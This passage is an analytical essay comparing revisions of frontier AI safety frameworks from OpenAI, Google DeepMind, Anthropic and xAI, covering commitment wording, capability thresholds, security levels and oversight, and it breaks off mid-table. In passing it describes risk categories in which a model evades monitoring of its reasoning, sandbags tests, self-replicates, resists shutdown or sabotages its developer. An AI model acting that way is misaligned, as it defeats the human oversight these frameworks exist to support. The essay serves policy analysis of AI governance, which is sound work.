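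The same provision can get different codes for different actors. OpenAI writes that its leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Coggins and colleagues code this as allowing the leadership to bypass risk evaluations and as denying the group power to block that decision. An analyst who asked only whether the framework binds "OpenAI" would miss this difference, so the analyst also needs to ask who acts and who can overrule them.

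Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework asks OpenAI to evaluate a few risks but does not require it to evaluate any. They find that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the company's chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so. In their view, it does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

That conclusion is stronger than the coding supports. The study finds no demands partly because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could demand anything, and a revision from "may" to "must" could never reach the top code. The coding tables also omit two of OpenAI's strictest commitments: that systems with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and that OpenAI will halt development at the Critical level. These may also deserve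 only "request", since the leadership makes the final decision, but the study needed to argue for that.

The finding about "Medium" models is also doubtful. Coggins and colleagues code it as "encourage" because OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" labels. But OpenAI's 2023 framework already let it deploy medium-risk models, so "allow" seems the better code. They report no measure of agreement between coders, and they describe the effect of the competitor clause as "allows" in one place and "encourages" in another. They acknowledge that they studied only one framework and three actors. An analyst comparing versions would have to code both with the same rules, and would do better to define "demand" by the framework's wording and record enforcement separately.

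### Why a raw count misleads

Even careful coding can produce a misleading total. Suppose a developer revises a framework that has three firm commitments. The developer deletes the most important one, splits another into three sentences, and adds ten minor duties.

| Duty | Old sentences | New sentences | Weight | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a dangerous model until outside testers fail to break its safeguards | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
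| Publish a report on the tests, their results and their limits | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Review the framework every year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten minor duties, such as keeping staff training records | 0 | 10 | 1 each | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **3** | **14** | | **26** | **16** |

The new version has almost five times as many commitments by raw count. Counting its three sentences about test reports as one commitment only reduces the total to 12. When the analyst weights each duty, the score falls from 26 for the old version to 16 for the new one, which better reflects the loss of the only rule that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

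With weighting, a developer can't gain credit by splitting sentences and gains less from padding. But the verdict now depends on the weights. If the rule on withholding models is worth 10 points instead of 20, the two versions tie at 16. If it is worth 5, the new version wins 16 to 11. Stelling and colleagues likewise weight their criteria by their own assessment of what matters for managing risk.

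The analyst also has to decide what counts as one duty. Version 3.0 of Google's framework includes its post-deployment passage on safety cases twice, once for misuse and once for AI research. The analyst could count this as one procedure or as two duties covering different risks, but should count version 2.0 the same way.

A firm commitment may deserve little weight. xAI's limit on dishonesty in the MASK test is exact and checkable, yet a model could meet it while being dishonest 49% of the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recommends additional techniques to catch a model attempting catastrophic actions, even if the developer believes the model is reliably aligned. A commitment to use one of these techniques could deserve more weight than the MASK limit, even if its wording were less exact.

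Every duty affected by a competitor clause should count for less, but there is no formula for how much less. An analyst might take a little off for OpenAI's clause, which requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards that stay above the rival's, and more for Google's, which requires neither. It helps to set the weights and discounts before reading the new version, because an analyst who already has a verdict in mind can easily choose numbers that support it.

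## Comparing capability thresholds and the risks covered

A firm commitment to add safeguards has no effect until a model reaches the capability threshold that triggers it. A developer can therefore weaken its framework by raising the threshold, even if it keeps every "will" and "must". Thresholds are hard to compare because few contain numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies they assessed at 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and cite "meaningful uplift" as typical wording. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives to someone who wants to do harm.

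### A test of stringency

A new threshold is at least as strict as the old one if every model that would have crossed the old one would also cross the new one. To test this, the analyst looks for a counterexample, a real or imagined model that crosses the old threshold but not the new one. If there is even one, the new threshold fails the test. The analyst should also run the test in the other direction, because the new threshold may catch models that the old one missed. If there are counterexamples in both directions, the two thresholds are incomparable.

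Suppose the old threshold is breaking into three of ten practice networks without human help.

| New threshold | Deciding example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten networks | A model that breaks into four crosses only the old threshold | Looser |
| Three of the ten networks, or one real bank | A model that breaks into only the bank crosses only the new threshold | Stricter |
| Two of the ten networks, both within an hour | A fast model that breaks into two crosses only the new threshold, and a slow one that breaks into six crosses only the old | Incomparable |
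| "A serious ability to break into networks" | A model that breaks into four crosses the old threshold, and may or may not cross the new one | Unclear |

Adding an alternative to a capability threshold with "or" can only make it stricter, because it gives models another way to cross, while adding a condition with "and" can only make it looser. Deletions have the opposite effect, so a developer that removes one of two alternatives has loosened the threshold even if the remaining wording is unchanged.

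For the vague threshold in the last row, the analyst can try the strictest and loosest reasonable readings. The new threshold fails the test if even the strictest reading misses a model that the old threshold caught, and passes if even the loosest reading catches every model that the old one did. Usually the result depends on the reading, in which case the analyst should record it as unclear and note the loss of specificity separately.

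### Vague thresholds and high ones

Outsiders can compare how high two thresholds are only if both are clearly defined. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which it acknowledges is a high bar. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would count under xAI's definition but probably not under OpenAI's. Google DeepMind uses the term "severe harm" without defining it, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same attack would count.

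A clearly stated high threshold can leave people exposed to serious harm, but critics can see it and argue for a lower one. A vague threshold might be low in practice if cautious staff interpret it, but new managers or a tight release schedule could raise it without any revision for an analyst to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit and show up only in responses such as restricting access or delaying a release. Outsiders may therefore learn where a vague threshold lay only after the company has made its decision.

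### Google DeepMind's thresholds in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Between February and September 2025, Google DeepMind rewrote all its CCLs for weapons, cyber attack and AI research. The table paraphrases the definitions and quotes the most important phrases.

| Area | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Significant help with scientific protocols for a low-resourced actor, which substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
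| Cyber attack: automation | Drastically cheaper attacks, from start to finish, on organisations with limited security | No such threshold |
| Cyber attack: uplift | Help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research: acceleration | The model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially from "historical rates" |
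| AI research: automation | Can fully automate the AI research pipeline at a competitive cost | Can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

Each of the two weapons thresholds could cover cases that the other misses. Google now counts help for medium-resourced actors, so a model useful only to a group with moderate resources could cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that greatly helps a lone attacker in a way that none of the reference scenarios covers might cross only the old threshold. Google does not describe those scenarios in the framework.

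"Additional expected harm at severe scale" can also plausibly be read in two ways, because "severe" could describe either the possible event or the expected harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point. The attack is severe, so on the first reading the model crosses the threshold. On the second, Google would have to decide whether the additional expected harm of 100 deaths a year (1% of 10,000) is severe. The old threshold did not raise this problem because it was based on the ability to cause a mass casualty event.

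The cyber thresholds probably became looser for simple attacks. A model that cheaply automated attacks on small businesses would have reached the automation CCL in Google DeepMind's version 2.0. In version 3.0, it would reach a CCL only if Google considered those attacks "high impact" and the resulting harm severe. It is unclear whether the thresholds became looser or stricter for sophisticated attacks. A model that cut the cost of attacking a power grid from $1 million to $200,000 would not have met version 2.0's requirement of a tenfold reduction, but Google might well call it "sufficient uplift" under version 3.0.

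The most obvious change to the AI research threshold is the removal of "2x", though version 2.0 gave that figure only as an example. The new baseline, "historical rates", may matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be twice the 2020–2024 rate but only a third faster than in 2025. If Google includes recent years in the baseline, each acceleration raises the rate of progress needed to reach the threshold. If it goes back to slower years before 2020, the threshold could be lower than before.

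Deleting "can" has a clearer effect. A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that Google had not yet used for this, would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one. The new threshold therefore fails the test however one reads "historical rates". Google would also recognise the danger later, because the acceleration has to happen first.

The automation threshold probably became stricter, or at least no looser. A model that meets the old threshold by automating the whole research pipeline should also meet the new one, because it should be able to automate any single team's work. The new threshold is much easier to cross if "any team" means at least one team, and about the same as the old one if it means every team.

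### Google DeepMind's case for the new definitions

Flynn and colleagues describe these changes as an improvement. They write that Google DeepMind "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance, and that the company still applies safeguards before models reach a CCL.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that the old thresholds mostly measured abilities, which do not always lead to harm. If attacks become ten times cheaper but defences improve just as quickly, the number of successful attacks may not rise. Google DeepMind conceded in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real-world harm, and said it had chosen them to be conservative. The new definitions refer to harm directly, so Google could avoid applying its most demanding safeguards to models that pose little danger.

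But outsiders can test an ability much more easily than they can estimate expected harm, which also depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. The new definitions may be more precise for Google's staff, who can see the scenarios, but less specific for everyone else. In version 3.0, Google also dropped the statement that its critical capability levels are conservative.

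If Google raises a critical capability level (CCL), the safeguards it applies below that level only partly make up for the change. Under version 3.0, Google considers the severe risk from a model that reaches no CCL acceptable for both further development and release. Moving the threshold therefore changes which models Google can release without a safety case.

### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google left the wording of the CCLs for misuse and AI research unchanged and added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model reaches the first if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors enough uplift to create a material risk of such harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The second concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight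 so well that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

TCLs differ from the alert thresholds that Google already used, as a member of GovAI's team explains in a 2026 review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. An alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, while a TCL marks a danger in its own right. Under version 3.1, Google may update an alert threshold if a model reaches it but remains far from the CCL and the model's risks remain acceptable. The framework gives no values for these thresholds, so outsiders would not notice if one changed.

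Adding a threshold below an unchanged CCL easily passes the stringency test, because every model that triggered a response before still does. The GovAI reviewer welcomes the TCLs because they trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, and recommends that other companies consider something similar.

The reviewer also objects that Google DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The weapons TCL and CCL describe much the same help for the same actors, so the amount of harm is the main difference between them. Google's glossary doesn't clarify the boundary, since it defines TCLs by repeating the phrase "significant but not severe". If a model could help a group carry out a chemical attack that killed 400 people, outsiders could not tell which level the model had reached. The level matters because a model at a CCL needs a safety case, while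 one at a TCL needs only a simpler risk assessment.

The blurred line could make the framework weaker or stronger. Cautious staff might have treated a borderline model as having reached the CCL under version 3.0, but they could place it in the lower tier under version 3.1. However, a model that fell just short of the CCL would now get an assessment that it might otherwise have missed. The second effect will probably be more common, since models tend to reach the lower level first. Google could remove much of the doubt by stating a number of deaths or an amount of damage, as OpenAI and xAI do.

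The stealth TCL's definition is almost identical to that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, the first of two misalignment CCLs in versions 2.0 and 3.0. The GovAI reviewer calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model has reached the threshold. That criticism is fair, but the definition also puts the burden of proof on Google. Read literally, the words "cannot rule out" mean that a model crosses the threshold whenever Google's tests are too weak to show that it is safe.

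Google removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that might undermine human control even while Google monitored their written reasoning. The only response Google had attached to this level was further research, so the deletion removes little protection, but it leaves no separate threshold for a model that can defeat monitoring. Google says in its change log that it merged misalignment into the AI research domain, but does not mention the missing level.

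Google has not set a TCL for cyber attack or harmful manipulation, though it says it may add more TCLs. A cyber TCL would be a good way to restore the threshold it deleted in 2025, which covered automated attacks on poorly defended organisations.

### xAI's deleted thresholds

xAI removed its thresholds altogether, which is much easier to judge. Stelling and colleagues report that its February 2025 draft included specific capability thresholds and that the final version in August did not. Any model that would have crossed the old thresholds now has nothing to cross, so the final text is looser however strict the draft was.

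xAI's final text does contain the numerical limits on answering restricted questions and on dishonesty, but these measure how a model behaves. A highly capable model could meet both limits by refusing dangerous requests and answering honestly. The limits would not reveal what an attacker could do with the same model after finding a way past its refusals.

Stelling and colleagues also cite a finding by AI Lab Watch that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI released the model in July 2025, between the draft and the final text, so it broke no threshold in force, and exceeding the draft values does not prove that Grok 4 was dangerous. xAI may have decided that the draft values were too low, but it could then have published higher ones and explained the change. Because it deleted them just after one of its models had exceeded them, outsiders cannot tell whether it was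 correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result.

### A four-part check for scope

A revision can also change which risks the framework covers. Companies like to announce new risks, so the analyst should ask four questions about each one:

1. Does the developer name the risk?
2. Does it set a threshold for it?
3. Does it test models against that threshold?
4. Does it have to do something when a model crosses the threshold?

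The next table applies these questions to three areas that Google DeepMind changed. Internal use is a stage of deployment rather than a risk, but the same questions work for it.

| Area | Version | Named? | Threshold? | Test? | Required response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 2.0 | No | No | No | No |
| | 3.0 | Yes | Exploratory CCL | Yes | Review before external release |
| | 3.1 | Yes | Exploratory CCL | Yes | Review before external release |
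| Misalignment | 2.0 | Yes | Two CCLs | Intended | Partial: a response plan, with monitoring optional |
| | 3.0 | Yes | Two CCLs, "illustrative only" | Not separately | Not separately |
| | 3.1 | Yes | One TCL | Yes | Regular assessments, and safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Internal use | 2.0 | Not separately | No | No | No |
| | 3.0 | Yes | AI research CCLs | Timed to external release | Review before large-scale use |
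| | 3.1 | Yes | AI research CCLs and the stealth TCL | Timed to external release | Review before high-risk use |

Harmful manipulation is a real addition because a model that reaches its threshold has to go through the same review as a model that could help with a cyber attack. Google defines the threshold as the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. It calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a great deal.

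Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework weakened the separate section on misalignment. Google DeepMind described the section as illustrative, attached no criteria for accepting the risk, and excluded misalignment from the list of domains in its risk assessment. Flynn and colleagues said that version 3.0 expanded the framework to address misaligned models that interfere with human control. This is true of models that reach an AI research CCL, because their safety cases have to consider misalignment. But a deceptive model that was mediocre at AI research would have crossed no threshold with a required response. Version 3.1 largely closes this gap, because the stealth TCL applies to a model regardless of its research ability.

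In version 3.1, Google changed its term for the internal use it covers from "large scale" to "high-risk". It defines high-risk uses as those that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The new term covers ten engineers who use a model to rebuild Google's security systems, which the old one would miss, but it leaves out a company-wide writing assistant that the old one would cover. Neither term is strictly broader, though the new one seems better aimed at the danger.

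The timing of the tests remains a weakness. In both versions, the only fixed deadline for Google's full assessment of a new model is the model's first external release. Google reviews internal use only for models that have reached a threshold, and it might use a model internally for months before finding out that the model has reached one. Google says it assesses models throughout development, but version 3.1 qualifies this with "as appropriate".

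### Which models the developer tests

A framework provides little protection against a risk if the developer tests too few models, even if the risk passes all four checks. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to reassess materially improved models, explaining that the improvements might undermine its reasons for accepting their risks.

In version 3.1, Google loosened the rule by turning this explanation into a second condition. Google now requires a new assessment only if the model has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine those reasons. This may avoid testing harmless updates, but it also means Google must judge how dangerous a model is before running the full tests that would measure it.

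OpenAI also changed its rule. In its beta framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for more efficient methods. Version 2 covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. The new rule drops the numerical trigger but expressly includes some AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

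### OpenAI's levels and categories

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. In 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical, explaining that the lower levels had played no operational part in its work. This is plausible, because extra security began at "high" under the 2023 framework and "medium" served mainly as the ceiling for a model's remaining risk after safeguards. Once OpenAI replaced that ceiling with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, "medium" had little use. However, outsiders lost a sign of how close a model was to High. Google DeepMind's new lower tier is more useful than OpenAI's old one because a model that reaches a TCL has to undergo a risk assessment.

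The remaining thresholds moved in different directions. For cybersecurity, a model used to reach Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across all software projects. In version 2, it only has to do so in many hardened, critical systems. A model that can attack all software can also attack those systems, and OpenAI left the other route to Critical essentially unchanged. The new threshold therefore passes the test and is stricter. OpenAI later placed Astra at this level.

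For biology, the High threshold became looser. In 2023, OpenAI counted a model as high-risk if it helped people with basic training create a known threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the expert criterion from High and kept a similar one at Critical, where the new threat has to be "highly dangerous". A model that enabled an expert to develop a new but fairly weak biological agent would have crossed the old High threshold but might cross neither threshold now.

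OpenAI also raised its Critical threshold for AI research and made it more specific. The 2023 version covered a model that could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A model that found the efficiency gain unaided, but worked no better or faster than a good human researcher, would cross only the old threshold. The new threshold is high, but it includes numbers that critics can dispute, unlike Google DeepMind's vague revised threshold for AI research.

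The changes to the categories are easier to see with the four-part check.

| Risk | Framework | Named? | Threshold? | Test? | Required response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Beta | Yes | Four levels | Yes | No release above "medium" after safeguards |
| | Version 2 | Only to exclude it | No | No | No |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Beta | Yes | Four levels | Yes | No release above "medium" after safeguards |
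| | Version 2 | Research Category | No | In development | Stronger safeguards, unspecified |
| Self-replication | Beta | Yes, under model autonomy | Critical level | Yes | No further development until safeguards reduce the risk |
| | Version 2 | Research Category | No | In development | Make it a Tracked Category |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks after adopting five criteria for them. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with older tools. The harm also has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company doesn't explain why the categories it excludes fail them. The last criterion may be the reason, since propaganda usually works slowly and a society can respond to it. Google also notes that harm from manipulation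 develops more slowly and that social defences can help, but it uses this to justify less costly security and still keeps the threshold.

In 2023, OpenAI also had a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", risks nobody had yet identified. Version 2 has a general risk assessment and periodic reviews of the categories, but no separate search for unknown risks. OpenAI does not mention this removal in its change log.

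The number of categories with thresholds that can hold up a release fell from four in OpenAI's 2023 framework to three in version 2. Version 2 also lists five Research Categories, which don't have such thresholds, so counting all eight names would wrongly suggest that the framework's scope had doubled.

OpenAI promises to study all five Research Categories and share summaries where feasible. One category is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a higher level of ability, which could make the results in every other category more reliable. However, OpenAI lists the specific measures for each category under the heading "Potential response", which makes them hard to enforce.

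A revised framework can give a risk its own heading without strengthening the commitments attached to it, as OpenAI's treatment of self-replication shows. In the 2023 version, a model that could survive and copy itself "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction, counted as Critical, and OpenAI committed to reducing the risk before developing the model further. Version 2 gives self-replication its own heading and a longer definition, which also covers resisting shutdown and committing crimes. But if a model showed this ability, OpenAI's listed response is to start tracking it. OpenAI would still have to write a threshold and decide what to do with a model that had already crossed it.

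## Comparing safeguards and oversight

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the public depends on the safeguards its developer has promised. A developer can describe a safeguard by stating its goal, naming the measure it will use, or setting a test that the measure must pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) does all three in its standards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of safeguards for models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

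| Type | Example from the ASL-3 standards | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anthropic is "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public |
| Measure | Anthropic expects roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks | The number of security staff |
| Test | Red teams show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | The result, if Anthropic publishes it |

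Anthropic leaves open how many hours the red team spends on the test, what access it has and what counts as failure, because the right standard depends on the company's other defences. This is reasonable, since a filter that fails once a week is less dangerous if the company fixes each hole within an hour than if it takes a month. But it also lets Anthropic decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it.

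### When to name the measure

Naming a specific measure helps most when nobody can test the goal directly. A year without a theft may mean that a company's security is excellent, or that no serious thief tried. But an auditor can check whether two people have to approve every use of the model weights. A rule like that also goes out of date slowly, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

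Safeguards built into the model or its filters become outdated much faster. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind called an automated monitor of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" for models that might undermine human control. Such a monitor works only while models write down the reasoning that matters, so Google DeepMind said developers should test it by attacking it in "control evaluations". Once the monitor could no longer pass, the model would count as having reached the next critical capability level (CCL). In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called the monitor "one possible mitigation" and removed the control evaluations. The softer wording sensibly avoids tying the company to one method, but removing the evaluations takes away the means of finding out when that method has stopped working.

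Anthropic moved from prescribing measures towards setting goals in October 2024, when it made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt them more easily. Some evidence suggests this worked, though it comes from Anthropic itself. The company says the deployment standard led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The standard doesn't mention classifiers, but a rule that required only training the model to refuse would have given Anthropic less reason to build them.

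On the day it published the new requirements, Anthropic also described the measures it planned to use, such as planting fake weights to trap intruders and requiring several people to approve access to the real ones. It called these descriptions non-binding. Anthropic can update them or drop a measure without revising the policy, so an analyst should save copies of these pages too.

If a developer replaces a specific measure with a goal, the analyst should look for a new test of whether the developer has met that goal. The safeguard may be as strong as before, or stronger, if the test is good. A revision that lacks a good test is less specific than the original, even if the developer has a good reason for wanting flexibility.

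### DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind takes its security goals from RAND, an American research institute that in 2024 described five levels of protection for model weights. Level 2 should stop skilled hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations.

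RAND also lists concrete measures for each level, but Google DeepMind adopts only the goals and principles. Its framework cites RAND's warning that the measures are not a compliance regime. A missing measure therefore does not prove that Google DeepMind has fallen short of a level.

The table shows what Google DeepMind recommended in version 2.0 of its framework, in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), and in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

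| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attack: uplift | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attack: automation | Level 2 | No such CCL | No such CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | No such CCL | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
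| AI research: automation | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind created "Security Level 2+", which extends RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as organised criminals. Examples of protection against insiders include a dedicated risk team, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. For outside groups, the examples include red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers, and specialists who search for intruders and can respond at any hour. Google DeepMind may also check training data for tampering and process untrusted files in an isolated environment.

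In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also extended its security goals to cover unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft. The stated goal in version 3.0 did not cover an employee secretly altering a model without copying it.

GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new level especially valuable now that companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat. The level is an improvement, but it is hard to judge how large, because all the examples follow the words "may include" and Google DeepMind could leave out any of them.

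The most useful protection against a dishonest employee may also be missing. Google DeepMind lists measures against "unilateral access", which stop one person from reaching the weights alone, only at level 3. It doesn't recommend level 3 for the weapons CCL because the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it from a well-protected company. But a criminal group, for example, could steal the weights for money and then sell or leak them to someone who wants a weapon. Google DeepMind may have had this in mind when it added the plus, but it kept the old reason almost word for word.

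### Whether DeepMind commits to the levels

No version commits Google DeepMind to a particular security level. Google DeepMind (2025) called the levels "recommendations" when it introduced version 2.0, and it still addresses them to the whole field. The GovAI reviewer's subheading that version 3.1 "commits to a higher security standard" is therefore too strong.

The recommendations have nevertheless become somewhat more important. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind began using them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable for further development. It would accept the risk "if, for example", its security reached the recommended level or it judged the existing security adequate otherwise. Version 3.1 deleted "for example", so the conditions now read like a complete list. The change log doesn't mention the deletion, which suggests that Google DeepMind wasn't seeking credit for tightening its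 rules.

Google DeepMind can still judge lower security adequate. It recommends no security level for the weapons TCL, so security for a model that reaches that TCL but not the CCL depends only on the company's judgement.

### Monitoring after release

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that someone should periodically review whether its safeguards were appropriate and effective. It listed the evidence for this review:

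- incidents of misuse and attempted misuse
- results of continued testing after the safeguards were in place
- statistics on how the company detects and escalates problems
- updated analysis of threats

Version 3.0 has no such list. It refers only to "post-market monitoring", without explaining what Google DeepMind monitors or how often anyone looks at the results. Besides weakening the wording on safety cases, the revision therefore removed a description of what a competent review would involve, which outsiders could have used. The loss of firm commitments was smaller, because the old passage said "should", named no reviewer and set no interval.

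Version 3.1 restores a little of this, as Google DeepMind now says monitoring includes information about incidents in the areas its framework covers and promises periodic assessments of models that reach the stealth TCL. Version 3.1 still lacks continued testing and detection statistics.

Google DeepMind may well do more than this in practice. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch. Such a report is a good place to look for the missing detail, but it covers one model and doesn't oblige the company to monitor the next one the same way.

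### The missing councils

In Version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised that when a model reached an alert threshold, it would have its response plan reviewed and approved by internal governance bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

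In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind no longer names the bodies responsible for oversight. Safety cases are reviewed by an "appropriate governance function", which is only slightly vaguer than the "appropriate corporate governance body" in version 2.0. The greater loss is that Google DeepMind no longer says anybody has to approve response plans. It also dropped a statement that a response plan might put deployment or development on hold.

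Google DeepMind has partly replaced the AGI Safety Council's review with an assessment of its own adherence to the framework, which it does at least once a year and unnamed governance bodies review. A yearly minimum is better than "periodically", but an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers are independent of the people who build and sell the models.

A framework that names a council can become outdated when the company reorganises, just as one that names a filter can become outdated. But the company can correct a name with one line in a change log. The old names also bound the company less than they seemed to, because the words "such as" left it free to use a different body.

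The governance section Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 is one paragraph long. It describes the company's governance as "well-established and comprehensive", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. It doesn't restore the names or the approval of response plans. The GovAI reviewer calls the section thin, noting that it doesn't explain how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree.

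### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's rules on security were firmer than Google DeepMind's. Under version 2.2 of its policy, certain models required the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic would pause training of comparable or more capable models until it had met the standard. A developer can still weaken such a rule by changing what the standard covers, as Anthropic did on 14 May 2025 in a footnote about employees who might steal model weights.

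| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Who is outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access |

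The new definition depends on access rather than skill. An ordinary engineer who can log in to the right system counts as sophisticated, while a trained spy without such access poses only a "basic" risk unless a state has compromised them. The revision made the text more specific but narrowed the standard. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic would defend against, so an analyst who skipped the footnotes would have missed the change.

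Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and explained it in the change log. For weapons, it worried about many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they barely affected the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it worried mainly that the AI system itself would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

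Critics replied that one theft could be enough to spread a model widely, whatever the thief's motive. They also pointed out that a rival with stolen weights could speed up its own AI research. And they doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercriminals, whom the standard still covered, if it wasn't protected against its own staff. Hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that employee's access.

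The strength of Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how many people have access, which the company did not disclose. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk of a theft is then about 0.5% with 50 people and about 18% with 2,000. The argument is fairly convincing if 50 people have access, but poor if 2,000 do.

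### What the date can prove

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had deployed all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2 standard, so this was its first release that had to meet the security standard it had just narrowed. Critics suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard, and that the company changed the text to avoid breaking its own policy.

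The date makes this suspicion reasonable, because the company had the most to gain from a narrower standard just before the release. The timing alone would be weaker evidence. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision on a random day has about a one in eleven chance of falling in the eight days before a release. This case is more troubling because Anthropic changed the same standard that the release brought into use.

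But the same facts also have an innocent explanation. Staff often find faults in a rule when they first prepare to apply it, and correcting the text before a release is more honest than ignoring it afterwards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had already begun implementing the standard in anticipation of future models. That is equally consistent with careful preparation and with finding out late that one requirement was too hard to meet.

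The date doesn't prove a breach either, because Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway or used temporary measures, which its policy allowed if they gave the same level of assurance. To settle this, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 required ASL-3 and whether the company's security met version 2.1 on that day. An analyst should record the dates of the revision and the next release, whether the changed clause affected that release, and what reason the developer gave. If a developer narrows a requirement just before a release, the analyst should have less confidence in its explanation and ask for evidence, but shouldn't score the change as a violation.

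### Four questions about oversight

The dispute over Opus 4 was hard to resolve partly because the people who could see the evidence worked for Anthropic. For each version of a framework, an analyst should ask who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, who can object, who can block the decision, and which people outside the company it tells. The table applies these questions to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

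| Question | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Anthropic 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
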